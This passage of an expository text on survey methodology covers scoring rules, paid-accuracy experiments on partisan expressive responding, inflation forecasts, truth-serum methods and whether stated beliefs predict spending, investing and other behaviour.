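Exaggeration costs little under the quadratic rule, however. If a perfect score earns $1, claiming certainty costs her 9 cents on average, and reporting 80% costs her one cent. A modest pleasure in blaming the president could easily be worth more to her than that. The rule also gives a cautious person a reason to move her answer towards 50%, since reporting 50% earns 75 cents whatever happens.

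Economists allow for people's caution about risk by letting the score set the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that honesty is best for anyone who prefers a better chance to a worse one. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested this method in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). They told participants the true probability of each event, so any other report was an error. People who saw the exact payments made more errors than people who learned only that honesty would give them the best chance of winning. In an early version of the paper, more than 40% of the reports from people who saw the exact payments were false, and most of these were too close to 50%.

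The unemployment example suggests why. By lowering her report from 70% to 60%, the woman loses 0.07 if unemployment rose and gains 0.13 if it didn't. That looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that the loss is more than twice as likely as the gain. Fully explaining the incentives can therefore distort the beliefs people report. Most experiments on political facts simply pay people for each correct answer.

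### Cheering for a party

When people give answers that are more partisan than their underlying perceptions, researchers call it expressive responding. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, wrote down a model of how it might respond to money. A respondent gains from being honest, from any payment, and from supporting her party. Take a question with two possible answers, one of which flatters Democrats, and a Democrat who thinks that answer has probability p of being true. She will give it if

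c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

Here c is the value the respondent places on cheering for her party and I is the payment for a correct answer, both in units of the value she places on honesty. If she thinks the flattering answer is only 30% likely to be true, without payment she will give it if c is at least 0.4. A payment of I = 1 raises the threshold to 0.8, so people with the same belief whose c is between 0.4 and 0.8 switch to the answer they think is more likely to be true. But if she thinks the two answers are equally likely, the threshold is zero at any payment, because cheering doesn't reduce her chance of being correct. A party gap that remains when people are paid may therefore come from people who are aware that they don't know the answer.

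In one of two experiments by Bullock and colleagues, 419 Democrats and Republicans answered online questions in October 2008 about subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush, with 20 seconds for each. Some participants earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for every correct answer. On a scale from the most Republican possible answer to the most Democratic, the parties' average answers were 11.8% of the scale apart without payment and 5.3% apart with it, a reduction of 55%. Bullock and colleagues estimated that a correct answer was worth about 17 cents, which implies that much of the original gap came from people who would stop favoring their party in their answers for very little money.

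The second experiment, in 2012, used 795 Democrats and Republicans from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Without payment, the gap between the parties' answers was 14.5% of the scale. It was 5.8% in a group paid between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. People in another group could also earn a fifth to a third as much by choosing "don't know". They did so 48% of the time, and the gap fell to 2.8%. Paying for correct answers therefore removed 60% of the gap, and paying for "don't know" as well removed 80%. On a question about the change in unemployment under Bush, these reductions would shrink a disagreement of about 0.9 percentage points to 0.4 and then 0.2.

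The last reduction is partly a product of the coding. Bullock and colleagues had to place the "don't know" answers somewhere on the scale, and they put those from Democrats and Republicans at the same point. If 48% of answers move to one point and the rest keep a gap of 5.8%, the overall gap falls to about 3.0%, almost exactly what they found. The payment for "don't know" shows that many people were unsure, but not that their partisan answers were insincere. A Republican with a sincere but weak hunch that unemployment hardly rose under Bush could sensibly take the certain payment for "don't know".

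Some partisans do misreport what they believe. In *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which picture had more people in it. Trump had claimed that his crowd was larger, but the photographs showed that Obama's was. About 15% of Republicans picked the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Carelessness or bad eyesight should be about as common in both parties, so roughly 11% of Republicans appear to have denied what they could see. The other 85% answered correctly, although the answer contradicted their own party's president.

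Loyalty can also affect what people say about their own habits. In *Lying for Trump?* (2022), Enrijeta Shino, Daniel Smith and Laura Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually cast their ballots and checked the answers against official records. Republican politicians had recently attacked voting by mail, and a sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by mail claimed to vote in person.

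Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, found little evidence that something similar explained why so many Republicans told pollsters that Joe Biden had won through fraud, as many commentators assumed after 2020. They tried two requests for honesty and an anonymous list experiment. They also let some people first express a related feeling, such as that electing Biden had been the wrong decision, in case the fraud question was just an outlet for it. None of these methods significantly reduced Republicans' support for the claim. The list experiment put support at 53%, compared with 55% for a direct question, though the margin of error on the difference was about 10 points.

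Graham and Yair let people bet on future events instead of paying them for "correct" answers about fraud, because a respondent who distrusts the researchers could earn the money by guessing what they think. In late November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would be president on 21 January. The researchers then offered them a choice of two tickets for a $100 draw, one valid only if Trump was president on that date and the other only if Biden was. The share choosing Trump fell to 20.9%, so about a fifth of those who had predicted that he would stay in office appear not to have meant it. In July 2021, amid rumours that Trump would return to the presidency by the end of August, 14.9% of Republicans in one random group predicted his return without a bet, and 14.5% in another bet on it in a $500 draw.

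The stakes were small: if there was one $500 prize among the 4,885 participants, a ticket was worth about ten cents. And although the answers were stable, fewer than 15% of Republicans may have really expected Trump back by September. About 8% of Democrats made the same prediction, with or without a bet, and they had no obvious partisan reason to do so. If a similar share of Republicans clicked carelessly or misread the question, the number of real believers was closer to half of what the survey showed. Even sincere belief can be tentative. Of the people who said that fraud had decided the 2020 election, about half were confident and the rest thought it only probable.

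The results of individual studies thus range from a large effect to almost none. Matthew Graham later reanalysed the original data from 44 American studies with about 71,000 respondents. On average, Democrats' and Republicans' answers were 19% of the scale apart in ordinary conditions and 14% apart when researchers tried to discourage expressive responding. Paying for correct answers removed about a third of the gap, while asking people to be honest or accurate removed much less.

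Researchers had mostly chosen these questions because they expected partisan answers. Even so, the average Democratic and Republican answers largely rose and fell together across 242 questions, with a correlation of 0.81. Expressive responding makes the parties look further apart than they are, but in most of these studies more than half of the gap remained.

### Forecasts of inflation

Central banks survey households about future inflation because people who expect prices to rise may spend sooner or ask for higher pay. The answers are often far too high, and almost no large survey pays for accuracy. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) tested whether paying for accuracy would improve the answers. In September 2024 they asked 1,000 Americans what inflation would be over the next year. Everyone received $2 at once and a second payment a year later.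 The second payment was a fixed $4 for some people, while others earned $10 for a perfect forecast, halved for each percentage point of error.

The average forecast was 6.1% among people who were not paid for the accuracy of that answer and 2.7% among those who were. Professional forecasters expected 2.1%. Payment also reduced the standard deviation of the answers from 23.8 to 17.0 points, which is still very large for a quantity that was then about 2.5%. A few extreme answers did not account for the change, because the two distributions still differed clearly after the researchers replaced the lowest and highest quarters of answers with the nearest remaining values. In one unpaid group, women's forecasts were on average 7 points higher than men's after adjustment for other characteristics. In the paid groups, the difference was about 3 to 4 points and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

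Some of these changes could have happened without anyone being dishonest or careless, because payment affects which number it is best to give. Suppose a man thinks there is an 80% chance of 3% inflation and a 20% chance of 15%. Without payment, he might reasonably report his average expectation, 5.4%. Under the payment rule, however, a forecast of 5.4% earns him about $1.52 on average and a forecast of 3% earns him about $8.00, so he will switch to 3% even though his beliefs haven't changed.

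A later question in the same survey creates a similar problem. People divided 100% among ranges of possible inflation, and some earned $10 times the share they had given the correct range. Someone who thinks three ranges have chances of 40%, 35% and 25% can expect to earn $3.45 by reporting those chances honestly and $4.00 by putting 100% on the most likely range. Drobot and colleagues acknowledge that their incentives don't strictly reward honesty, but say they chose them because people understand simple rules better. Danz and colleagues' results make that choice defensible, but it means that narrower forecasts under payment are not necessarily more truthful.

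Two members of the team, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), applied the design to politics in a preliminary paper, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*. They compared answers from September 2024, when Biden was president, with answers from March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. Each survey had about 1,000 participants, and about half of the first group also took the second. The researchers limited the influence of extreme answers before calculating the averages in the table.

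| Survey | Democrats' average forecast | Republicans' average forecast | Gap in averages (points) | Gap in medians (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, unpaid | 2.14% | 7.26% | 5.12 | 1.0 |
| September 2024, paid | 0.16% | 2.37% | 2.21 | 0.1 |
| March 2025, unpaid | 14.90% | −1.59% | 16.49 | 3.2 |
| March 2025, paid | 6.32% | −0.55% | 6.87 | 2.0 |

In both surveys, supporters of the party out of power forecast higher inflation, and payment narrowed the gap between the parties' forecasts. Rholes and Wabitsch report that payment removed about 70% of the gap, and conclude that most partisan disagreement about inflation is "cheap talk", by which they mean answers that people don't believe.

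The 70% refers to the distance between the two parties' whole distributions of answers, which is roughly how far answers would have to move, on average, to make one distribution match the other. Payment reduced this distance from 8.6 to 2.2 points in the first survey and from 18.2 to 6.1 in the second. The measure captures differences that a comparison of averages would miss, but it is sensitive to extreme answers. If 90 of 100 Democrats forecast 3% and the other ten forecast 60%, while every Republican forecasts 3%, the distance is 5.7 points. If those ten Democrats say 3% when paid, the distance falls to zero, even though the typical members of the two parties agreed all along. In March 2025, payment reduced the gap between the median Democrat and the median Republican by only 38%, as the last column of the table shows.

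Random variation also inflates the distance. Each distribution came from only about 100 Democrats or 60 Republicans, and two small samples of widely scattered answers will look different even if they come from identical groups. Anything that makes the answers less scattered, including people answering more carefully, will reduce the distance. Rholes and Wabitsch randomly reassigned people to the paid and unpaid groups to test whether the reduction could be due to chance, and found that it almost certainly wasn't. But this test would give the same result if payment had only discouraged careless answers in both parties.

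Rholes and Wabitsch also found that payment had its greatest effect on Republicans in the first survey and on Democrats in the second, which carelessness alone doesn't easily explain. The instructions and payments were the same, but the presidency had changed parties. They infer that people were exaggerating when their own party was out of power. But the unpaid answers may have been honest, as in the example of the man who reports 5.4% or 3%. People whose party has just lost power may see a small chance of economic disaster, include it in their answer when no one is paying, and leave it out when the payment rule rewards the most likely figure.

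### The same change of president, a different result

Graham studied economic perceptions in the same period and found little expressive responding. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports on the study of more than 2,500 people in April and May 2025. Graham asked them to predict unreleased official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation, and offered a random group $2 for a correct answer. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and by 0.38 with it, but that drop could easily be due to chance. When Graham counted only whether people expected conditions to improve, worsen or stay the same, payment did not change the gap.

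Both studies asked for predictions of official statistics, so their conflicting results can't be explained by saying that one asked for forecasts and the other for evaluations of the economy. They did differ in how far ahead people had to look. Rholes and Wabitsch's participants had to predict a full year of inflation under a new president, which should have left more room for sincere disagreement, yet payment had a larger effect on them.

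The size of the payments is a more promising explanation. In Rholes and Wabitsch's study, someone who was sure inflation would be 3% gave up $7.50 by answering 5%, while no one in Graham's could lose more than $2 by giving a partisan answer. But Bullock and colleagues removed 56% of the party gap with payments of 10 cents and 80% with payments of $1, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. Payments of 75 cents removed less of the gap than payments of 10 cents. In Graham's reanalysis, neither of the two experiments that varied the size of the payment gave convincing evidence that larger payments work better.

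The two studies also measured the gap differently. Graham expressed it in standard deviations. If a researcher divides each group's gap by that group's own spread, payment that halves both the gap and the spread will appear to have no effect. Rholes and Wabitsch used a measure that falls when the spread does. The 66% reduction they found in March 2025 becomes 58% if the gap is measured with averages and 38% if it is measured with medians.

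Graham's estimate is also imprecise because of his sample size. With 2,500 people divided equally by party and payment, and one score for each person, the margin of error on the change in his gap would be about 0.16 standard deviations. He found a reduction of 0.06, so the true effect could be anything from a slight widening to a reduction of about 0.22, or half of the gap. His result is compatible with the reduction of about a quarter that he found across earlier studies, and even with the 38% reduction in Rholes and Wabitsch's medians. Only a reduction as large as 70% is hard to reconcile with it. Most plausibly, much of that 70% came from extreme forecasts, and payment has a modest effect on the disagreement between ordinary Democrats and Republicans.

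### What changes when people are thinking of the money

People can respond to an accuracy incentive by thinking harder as well as by lying less. In Drobot and colleagues' experiment, participants whose first forecast could earn money spent one to two minutes longer on a survey that otherwise took about nine and a half minutes. They were also less likely to give a round number than the other participants, 91% of whom did.

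More thought can make an answer less partisan even if the first answer was sincere. A Republican asked about the economy under a Democratic president might first think that the president is incompetent, and so say that the economy is doing badly. If a correct answer would earn her a dollar, she might also remember that her sister found a job within a week. Researchers call the first answer a congenial inference. It fits Zaller's account of opinions, except that here party loyalty affects which considerations come to mind.

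Congenial inference is hard to distinguish from lying. Both should be more common among strong partisans, who care most about their side, and among educated people, who know which answers flatter it. Graham's reanalysis found no clear sign of either pattern, though both explanations predict them. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood tried to separate the two in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (2018) by mentioning the payment only after people had read the question. By then people have had time to form a biased first thought, so a change in the answer is more likely to reflect a decision not to lie. The method works only once, because people expect the payment on the next question.

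In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021), Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let people choose a source to consult before answering. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about a third but didn't change which sources people chose. If payment had made people more open-minded, they should have become more willing to consult sources that their own side distrusts. The result favours the explanation that some people lie when they aren't paid, although payment might also have made them reason more fairly about what they already knew.

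Participants can also look up the answer. Bullock and colleagues included questions about obscure historical facts that few people could answer in 20 seconds without help, and found that paid participants did no better on them. In a later survey by Drobot and colleagues, 15% of paid participants admitted consulting a source, compared with 8% of unpaid ones. If everyone who consults a source gives the same answer regardless of party, an extra 7 in 100 people doing so would reduce a party gap by about 7%. That is too little to explain most of the published effects, unless many more people looked things up than admitted it. Graham's participants spent longer on the questions and looked up answers more often when they could earn $2, but the party gap hardly changed.

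The hardest possibility to rule out is that people report what they think the researcher believes. A man who is convinced that the government falsifies its unemployment figures will still give the official figure if that earns him a dollar. An analyst who assumes that payment reveals beliefs will mistake this accurate answer for his belief, when his unpaid answer was the sincere one. Asking explicitly for the official figure avoids the confusion but changes the question to one about what the government has published. Having people bet on future events is better because no one knows the answer yet, but it works only for beliefs that imply a prediction.

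Ariel Malka and Mark Adelman raise a different objection in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2023). They argue that the wish to support one's side also drives political behaviour, so an unpaid survey answer may predict what people will do better than a paid one. A Trump supporter who says the 2020 election was stolen, without really believing it, may still act on the loyalty that made him say so. Bullock and colleagues' first experiment fits this argument. A one-standard-deviation difference in people's answers about the facts went with a 22-percentage-point difference in their intention to vote for Obama when they were unpaid, but only 13 points when they were paid.

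Bullock and colleagues interpret the same numbers as a warning. If an unpaid answer is partly a declaration of loyalty, it will predict a vote, because a vote also expresses loyalty. A researcher could then conclude that voters punish presidents for a bad economy when they are really calling the economy bad because they dislike the president. Malka and Adelman are right that unpaid answers can be useful for prediction, but people can act as if they believe something without believing it. A campaign manager may only need to know how people will vote, whereas anyone hoping to change voters' minds with better information needs to know what they believe.

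### When there is no answer key

All these payments require a correct answer that someone can check. There is none for questions such as whether a person liked a film or has ever falsified research data. Drazen Prelec proposed a solution in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person answers the question and also predicts what percentage of other people will give each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn a high score:

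score for an answer = log(share who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

If 30% of people say yes and the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for yes was 20%, each person who said yes scores log(0.30 ÷ 0.20), about 0.41 using natural logarithms. If the other 70% say no and the geometric mean of the predictions for no was 80%, each person who said no scores log(0.70 ÷ 0.80), about −0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions. With these answers, someone who predicted 30% yes would score 0, the maximum, and someone who predicted 50% would score −0.08.

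The method can reward a minority answer, as it did with yes in this example. It relies on people treating their own opinion or experience as evidence about everyone else. Suppose all researchers start out thinking it equally likely that 20% or 40% of researchers have falsified data. A researcher who has done it should then consider 40% twice as likely as 20%, and predict that about 33% have. One who hasn't should predict about 29%. The researcher who has falsified data therefore expects other people to underestimate how common it is, which makes yes look like the answer that will be surprisingly common.

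If everyone else is honest, a researcher who has done what the question asks about expects a score of about 0.05 for saying yes and −0.06 for saying no. A researcher who hasn't done it expects about −0.10 for saying yes and 0.01 for saying no. Each expects a higher score for telling the truth, even though no one can check what either has done.

This argument depends on strong assumptions. People must share the same starting beliefs, draw the same conclusions from the same experience, and expect others to answer honestly. The sample must also be large enough that one person's answer hardly affects the result. The argument fails for someone who thinks of herself as unusual, because she won't treat her own case as evidence about anyone else. The differences in expected score are also small, as they are under the quadratic rule, so a researcher with a career to protect has little financial reason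 to confess.

The method has nevertheless changed people's answers in several tests. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists. They told some respondents that the more truthful their answers were, as judged by this method, the more would be donated to a charity of their choice. In that group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, and the incentive had a greater effect for practices that the psychologists found harder to defend. Few people have a reason to confess falsely to fraud, so the higher admission rates suggest greater honesty, though they don't prove it.

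In other tests, the researchers knew more about the true answers. For *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people which items on a list they recognised, some of which were invented. People paid using the method claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Morgan Frank and colleagues found that the method also improved honesty in large online samples where they knew what distribution of honest answers to expect.

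It is less clear that the formula itself caused these improvements. Few survey respondents could work out their best answer from a ratio of shares and predictions, so researchers usually tell them that the truth will score highest. Respondents who believe this have a reason to be honest even if it is false, so a meaningless formula might work just as well, at least until people learned that it was meaningless. Danz and colleagues' results suggest that explaining the formula in full could make answers less truthful.

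Peer prediction, a related family of methods, pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), with product ratings as one use. The system uses a buyer's rating to update its forecast of the next buyer's rating, then pays the first buyer according to how accurate the updated forecast is. If one buyer's good experience makes it more likely that the next buyer will have one, and other buyers are honest, the first buyer does best by being honest too.

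However, buyers can also earn well by all giving the same rating, whatever they think of the product. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Xi Alice Gao and her colleagues had people play such a game repeatedly online. Many players learned to coordinate on answers that carried no information, while most players whose pay did not depend on other people's answers told the truth.

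## Whether stated beliefs predict later behaviour

Paying people for accuracy shows whether they stand by an answer when money depends on it. But a central bank surveying households, or an employer surveying its staff, usually wants to know whether the answers help predict what people will do. Answers may predict this well even if they are exaggerated, or not at all even if they are sincere.

### Attitudes as causes and as effects

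Bertrand and Mullainathan argued in 2001 that the harm from survey error depends on how a researcher uses the answers. She may use an attitude to explain something else, as when she asks whether ambitious people earn more, or she may try to explain the attitude itself, as when she asks whether education reduces prejudice.

Take ambition and pay. Suppose that each extra point of true ambition, A*, raises a person's pay by b dollars, and that people's answers equal A* plus random noise, e. If the researcher estimates the effect from the answers, she will find on average

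estimated effect = b × Var(A*) / (Var(A*) + Var(e))

where Var stands for variance, a measure of how much something differs from person to person. The fraction is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from real differences in ambition. If half of the variation is noise, the fraction is 0.5, and a true effect of $1,000 a year appears as $500. Statisticians call this attenuation. The researcher gets the direction right but underestimates the size, and surveying more people only makes her more certain of the $500. Asking everyone twice and averaging the answers helps more. It halves the variance of the noise, which raises the estimate to about $667.

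Controlling for other characteristics can make attenuation worse. Suppose that family background accounts for half of the real variation in ambition and none of the noise. If the researcher compares only people from similar families, she loses half of the real variation and keeps all of the noise. The real share of the measured variation falls to 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third, and she finds an effect of $333.

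Random noise does less harm when the attitude is what she wants to explain, because it makes her estimate less precise without biasing it. Error linked to people's characteristics is more harmful because it can look like a difference in attitude, as it did between the two groups with equal support for a policy.

Bertrand and Mullainathan give the example of a fall in reported racism. Fewer people may hold racist views, or more of those who do may be reluctant to admit it, so the answers alone can't show whether anyone has changed their mind.

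They concluded that researchers can use subjective answers to explain behaviour, but should not try to explain the answers themselves. That rule would invalidate most research on happiness and public opinion, and it seems too strict where researchers have evidence about the error, as they do for the Swiss citizenship votes. Using the answers to explain behaviour can also mislead. If people who exaggerate their ambition in surveys also exaggerate their achievements to their bosses, their answers will predict pay partly because they measure boasting.

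### Pay, and changes in pay

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether survey answers predict later outcomes, using repeated surveys from 1980 to 1986 of young Americans leaving school. Respondents' stated attitudes predicted their later earnings, as did their reservation wages, the lowest pay they said they would accept. People who said they were satisfied with their jobs were more likely to stay in them. The answers were therefore not pure noise.

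The results don't show that the attitudes affected pay. A valuable skill may lead a young woman both to ask for a high wage and to earn one. To control for lasting differences between people, Bertrand and Mullainathan also looked at changes within the same person, and found that changes in most attitudes did not predict changes in pay.

One explanation is that the attitudes had merely reflected something stable, such as skill or upbringing. Attenuation is another. When a researcher studies changes, the fraction becomes

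(1 − ρ) × Var(A*) / ((1 − ρ) × Var(A*) + Var(e))

where ρ is the correlation between people's true attitudes on the two occasions. Real attitudes change slowly, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the real variation, while each answer brings its own fresh noise. If ρ is 0.8 and half of the variation in each answer is noise, the fraction is one sixth, and the $1,000 effect appears as $167. A study could easily miss an effect of that size.

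The school leavers' answers are therefore good evidence that attitudes help predict later pay, but we can't learn much from them about whether changing an attitude would change anyone's pay. Similarly, an employer can use job satisfaction to predict which staff are likely to leave without knowing why they leave, but one who hopes to keep staff by making them more satisfied needs to know whether dissatisfaction causes them to leave.

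### After an election

Elections help separate changes in belief from changes in economic conditions, because many people change their views of the economy overnight, before any policy has changed. Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2015), in *Government Economic Policy, Sentiments, and Consumption*, studied the American elections of 2000 and 2008, when the presidency changed parties. They matched people in the University of Michigan's consumer survey to their counties and compared counties by how they had voted. As soon as the result was known, ratings of the government's economic policy rose in counties that had favoured the winner, relative to those that had not. Ratings would differ by 1.4 standard deviations between a county that voted entirely for the winner and one that voted entirely against him. Incomes, taxes and government payments did not change differently in Republican and Democratic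 counties, so a change in real economic conditions is an unlikely explanation.

Neither election had a clear effect on purchases of new cars. After Barack Obama won in 2008, people in places that had opposed him reported weaker plans to buy cars, but the researchers found no clear effect on car sales or credit-card spending. They could rule out a rise of more than 7 percentage points in the growth of car sales, or 3.4 points in credit-card spending, for each standard deviation of optimism. These limits are not especially tight, since two counties that voted 70 to 30 in opposite directions could still have differed by almost 2 points in credit-card spending.

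Donald Trump's victory in 2016 provided a stronger test. His supporters' relative optimism rose three to four times as much as that of Obama's supporters had after Obama's victories, according to Chicago Booth's *Trump supporters say they're optimistic. They're not spending*. Republicans told Gallup that their spending had gone up by 6%, but by June 2017 car purchases had not risen in counties that had voted heavily for Trump. The published version of the research, *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, 2023), also found large shifts in expectations and no effect on household spending.

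Other researchers have found that consumer behaviour does respond to election results. Kamdar and Ray (2024), in *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, report that in the weeks after the 2016 election, spending was higher in ZIP codes with a larger Republican vote. After Joe Biden won in 2020, Republican households' spending fell relative to Democratic households', but the effect was weaker and harder to interpret because the two groups' spending had differed since the start of the pandemic. They also cite earlier studies that found partisan effects on taxable sales in American counties and on car purchases in Australia. Krupenkin, Hill and Rothschild (2021) found that Democrats searched less online for houses and cars after the 2016 election. In New York State, car registrations rose more in Republican ZIP codes than in Democratic ones in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the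 national county figures.

Timing may explain some of this disagreement. Kamdar and Ray looked mainly at frequent purchases over a few weeks. If a household spends 2% more for four weeks and then returns to normal, its spending for the year rises by only 0.15%. Celebratory spending of that size could be real and still make no visible difference to annual sales.

The largest effect is in home buying. Cao and Wu (2023), in *Partisan Expectations and Behavior in the U.S. Housing Market*, linked property records from 2010 to 2023 to about 48 million registered voters in six states. They found that people bought about 17% more homes when their own party held the White House. Only about five voters in 1,000 bought a home in a typical year, so the difference is less than one extra purchase per 1,000 voters a year. Stated views changed much more. After the 2016 election, the odds that a supporter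 of the winning party called it a good time to buy a home rose by a factor of 2.7, which would raise a 50% share to 73%.

The presidency changed parties only twice in those 14 years, and one change came during a pandemic. Anything else that encouraged Republicans to buy homes under Trump, or Democrats to buy them under Obama and Biden, could account for part of the 17%.

### The country's economy and one's own

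A household's spending should depend more on its own prospects than on the nation's. In *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, Wang, Koh and Monninger (2026) compared people's expectations for the national economy with their expectations for themselves across 12 presidential elections since 1980. When the presidency changed parties, Democrats and Republicans reversed their views about national conditions such as unemployment. Their expectations about their own finances and their risk of losing their jobs changed much less or hardly at all. A Republican who thinks a Democratic president will ruin the economy may still expect to keep receiving her salary and budget on that basis.

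Most of the respondents had not been asked about their party, so Wang and colleagues inferred it from characteristics such as age, education and region. The inference was correct for 56.7% of the people whose party they could check. In a population split evenly between two parties, that accuracy would shrink any real gap between them to about 13% of its size. The statistical model allows for such mistakes, which should shrink both sorts of gap in the same proportion, so they can't easily explain why one gap is so much larger than the other. But a modest partisan effect on personal expectations could go undetected.

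Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) reached a similar conclusion from Gallup's daily polls, in which people gave more partisan answers about society than about their own finances. Kamdar and Ray disagree, finding that a single scale from optimism to pessimism accounts for people's views of both the economy and their own finances, and that people's positions on it tend to reverse when the White House changes parties. If they are right, partisans do become gloomier about their own money when their party loses the White House, and the small change in their spending is more surprising.

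### Investors and their portfolios

Expectations about the stock market bear directly on how much of one's savings to hold in shares. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Stefano Giglio and his colleagues surveyed clients of the investment company Vanguard every two months and linked the answers to the clients' accounts. Investors who expected higher returns held more of their portfolios in shares, about 0.7 percentage points more for each extra percentage point of expected return over the next year.

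A common textbook formula implies a much stronger link:

share in stocks = (expected return − safe return) / (γ × σ²)

Here γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk and σ is the standard deviation of stock returns. If γ is 4 and σ is 20%, one extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share in stocks by 6.25 percentage points, about nine times the increase Giglio and colleagues found.

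Noise cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. It would have to make up about 89% of the variation in the answers to shrink 6.25 to 0.7, yet the same investors tended to stay optimistic or pessimistic from one survey to the next. Their accounts suggest that delay in acting on beliefs is a better explanation. A change in an investor's beliefs did little to predict when she would trade, but when she did trade, her beliefs helped predict whether she bought or sold shares, and how much. The link between beliefs and behaviour was also stronger among people who traded often, paid attention to their accounts or were confident in their forecasts. Many of the others presumably meant what they said but hadn't yet acted on it.

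These investors had money at a large investment company and chose to answer a survey about it, so their beliefs probably affect their choices more than most people's do.

### Dutch households and inflation

Vellekoop and Wiederholt (2019), in *Inflation Expectations and Choices of Households*, studied a broader group. Their main sample had 2,131 households, observed between 2008 and 2016. They linked answers from a yearly Dutch survey to tax, bank and car-registration records. The survey asked people to choose the most likely rate of inflation over the next 12 months, from 1% to 10%. In standard economic models, people who expect prices to rise quickly have a reason to buy now and save less, unless interest rates rise too.

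When a household's inflation forecast rose by one percentage point, the household saved about €250 less that year, measured by the change in its net worth. The reduction was €400 after adjusting for expected changes in mortgage rates and house prices, though only about half of the observations included those answers. A household with a forecast one point higher than another's was also 4.3 percentage points more likely to acquire a car in the next 12 months. This effect is surprisingly large, since only about 10% of households acquired a car in a year, and lasting differences between households may account for some of it.

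Only a little over a third of people gave the same forecast a year later. Some jumped from a moderate figure to 10% and back, and the researchers treated the 10% answers as mistakes and dropped them. If the remaining answers still contained random noise, the true effect on saving would be larger than €250.

In *Beliefs About the Economy are Excessively Sensitive to Household-Level Shocks*, Taubinsky, Butera and colleagues (2024) linked a monthly Danish survey to official records. They found that people gave higher inflation forecasts when their own incomes had recently fallen, although these income changes were almost unrelated to actual inflation. People also gave higher forecasts in a month when they or a close relative had visited an emergency room, and their estimates of past inflation rose even more. Taubinsky and colleagues suggest that bad events bring other bad memories to mind, including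 memories of rising prices.

Bad luck could produce part of the Dutch result even if no one acted on a forecast. A family with a sick child may have extra costs, save less that year and also give a gloomier answer about prices. Comparing the same household over time doesn't solve the problem, because the illness is a change within the household. Vellekoop and Wiederholt controlled for income but could not control for every kind of misfortune. The car purchases are harder to explain this way, since a family in trouble is usually less likely to buy a car.

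### Asking for a probability

These studies treat beliefs as something researchers should measure directly. Economists more often infer beliefs from choices, but Manski (2004) argued in *Measuring Expectations* that this usually can't be done, because most choices fit more than one combination of wants and beliefs.

Manski's example is the ultimatum game. One player offers another a share of a sum of money. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Many people offer half, which experimenters have taken as a sign that they value fairness. The table works out the example for $100. Each column gives the first player's beliefs about the chance that an offer will be accepted.

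| First player's aim | Chance rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $50 | Chance rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $50 | Chance rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible for herself | $25 | $50 | $50 |
| A fair result for both players | $50 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six kinds of player offer exactly half, and two of those four care only about their own money. If the researcher also knows what a player expects, she can tell selfish players from fair ones in the first and last columns. In the middle column both offer $50, so she could not tell them apart even if she knew their beliefs perfectly.

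Economists have usually avoided the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible, because a teenager deciding whether to go to college would have to know how much a degree will raise her earnings, a question on which labour economists with large data sets disagree. He recommends asking people directly for their expectations, as probabilities. If a woman says she is "fairly unlikely" to lose her job, researchers have to guess what she means. If she says the chance is 20%, they can use that number in a model of her choices and compare it with how often people like her lose their jobs.

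Asking for probabilities also solves a problem with questions about intentions, which Manski had analysed in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1990). Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 40% chance of buying a car next year. If asked whether they will buy one, they should all say no, because that is the likelier outcome for each of them. Their answers suggest that nobody will buy a car, but about 400 of them will, even though everyone answered honestly and judged their chances correctly. If the researcher asked for probabilities instead, the average answer would be 40%.

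Stated probabilities also have faults. People round them, and some say 50% when they mean they have no idea. Manski suggests letting people give a range, such as 30% to 60%, when they can't settle on one number. His case for using stated probabilities also depends largely on people reporting the probabilities they believe. The experiments with paid forecasts give some reason to doubt that they do where politics is involved, but people have much less reason to exaggerate about job loss or car purchases.

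### Feelings and exits

Ratings of feelings, such as 6 out of 10, can predict later behaviour even though feelings, unlike probabilities, have no obvious unit. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald tested such ratings using about 700,000 observations of people in Germany, Australia and Britain tracked over several decades. People who gave low ratings were later more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and to go to hospital. A single rating predicted these outcomes better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person.

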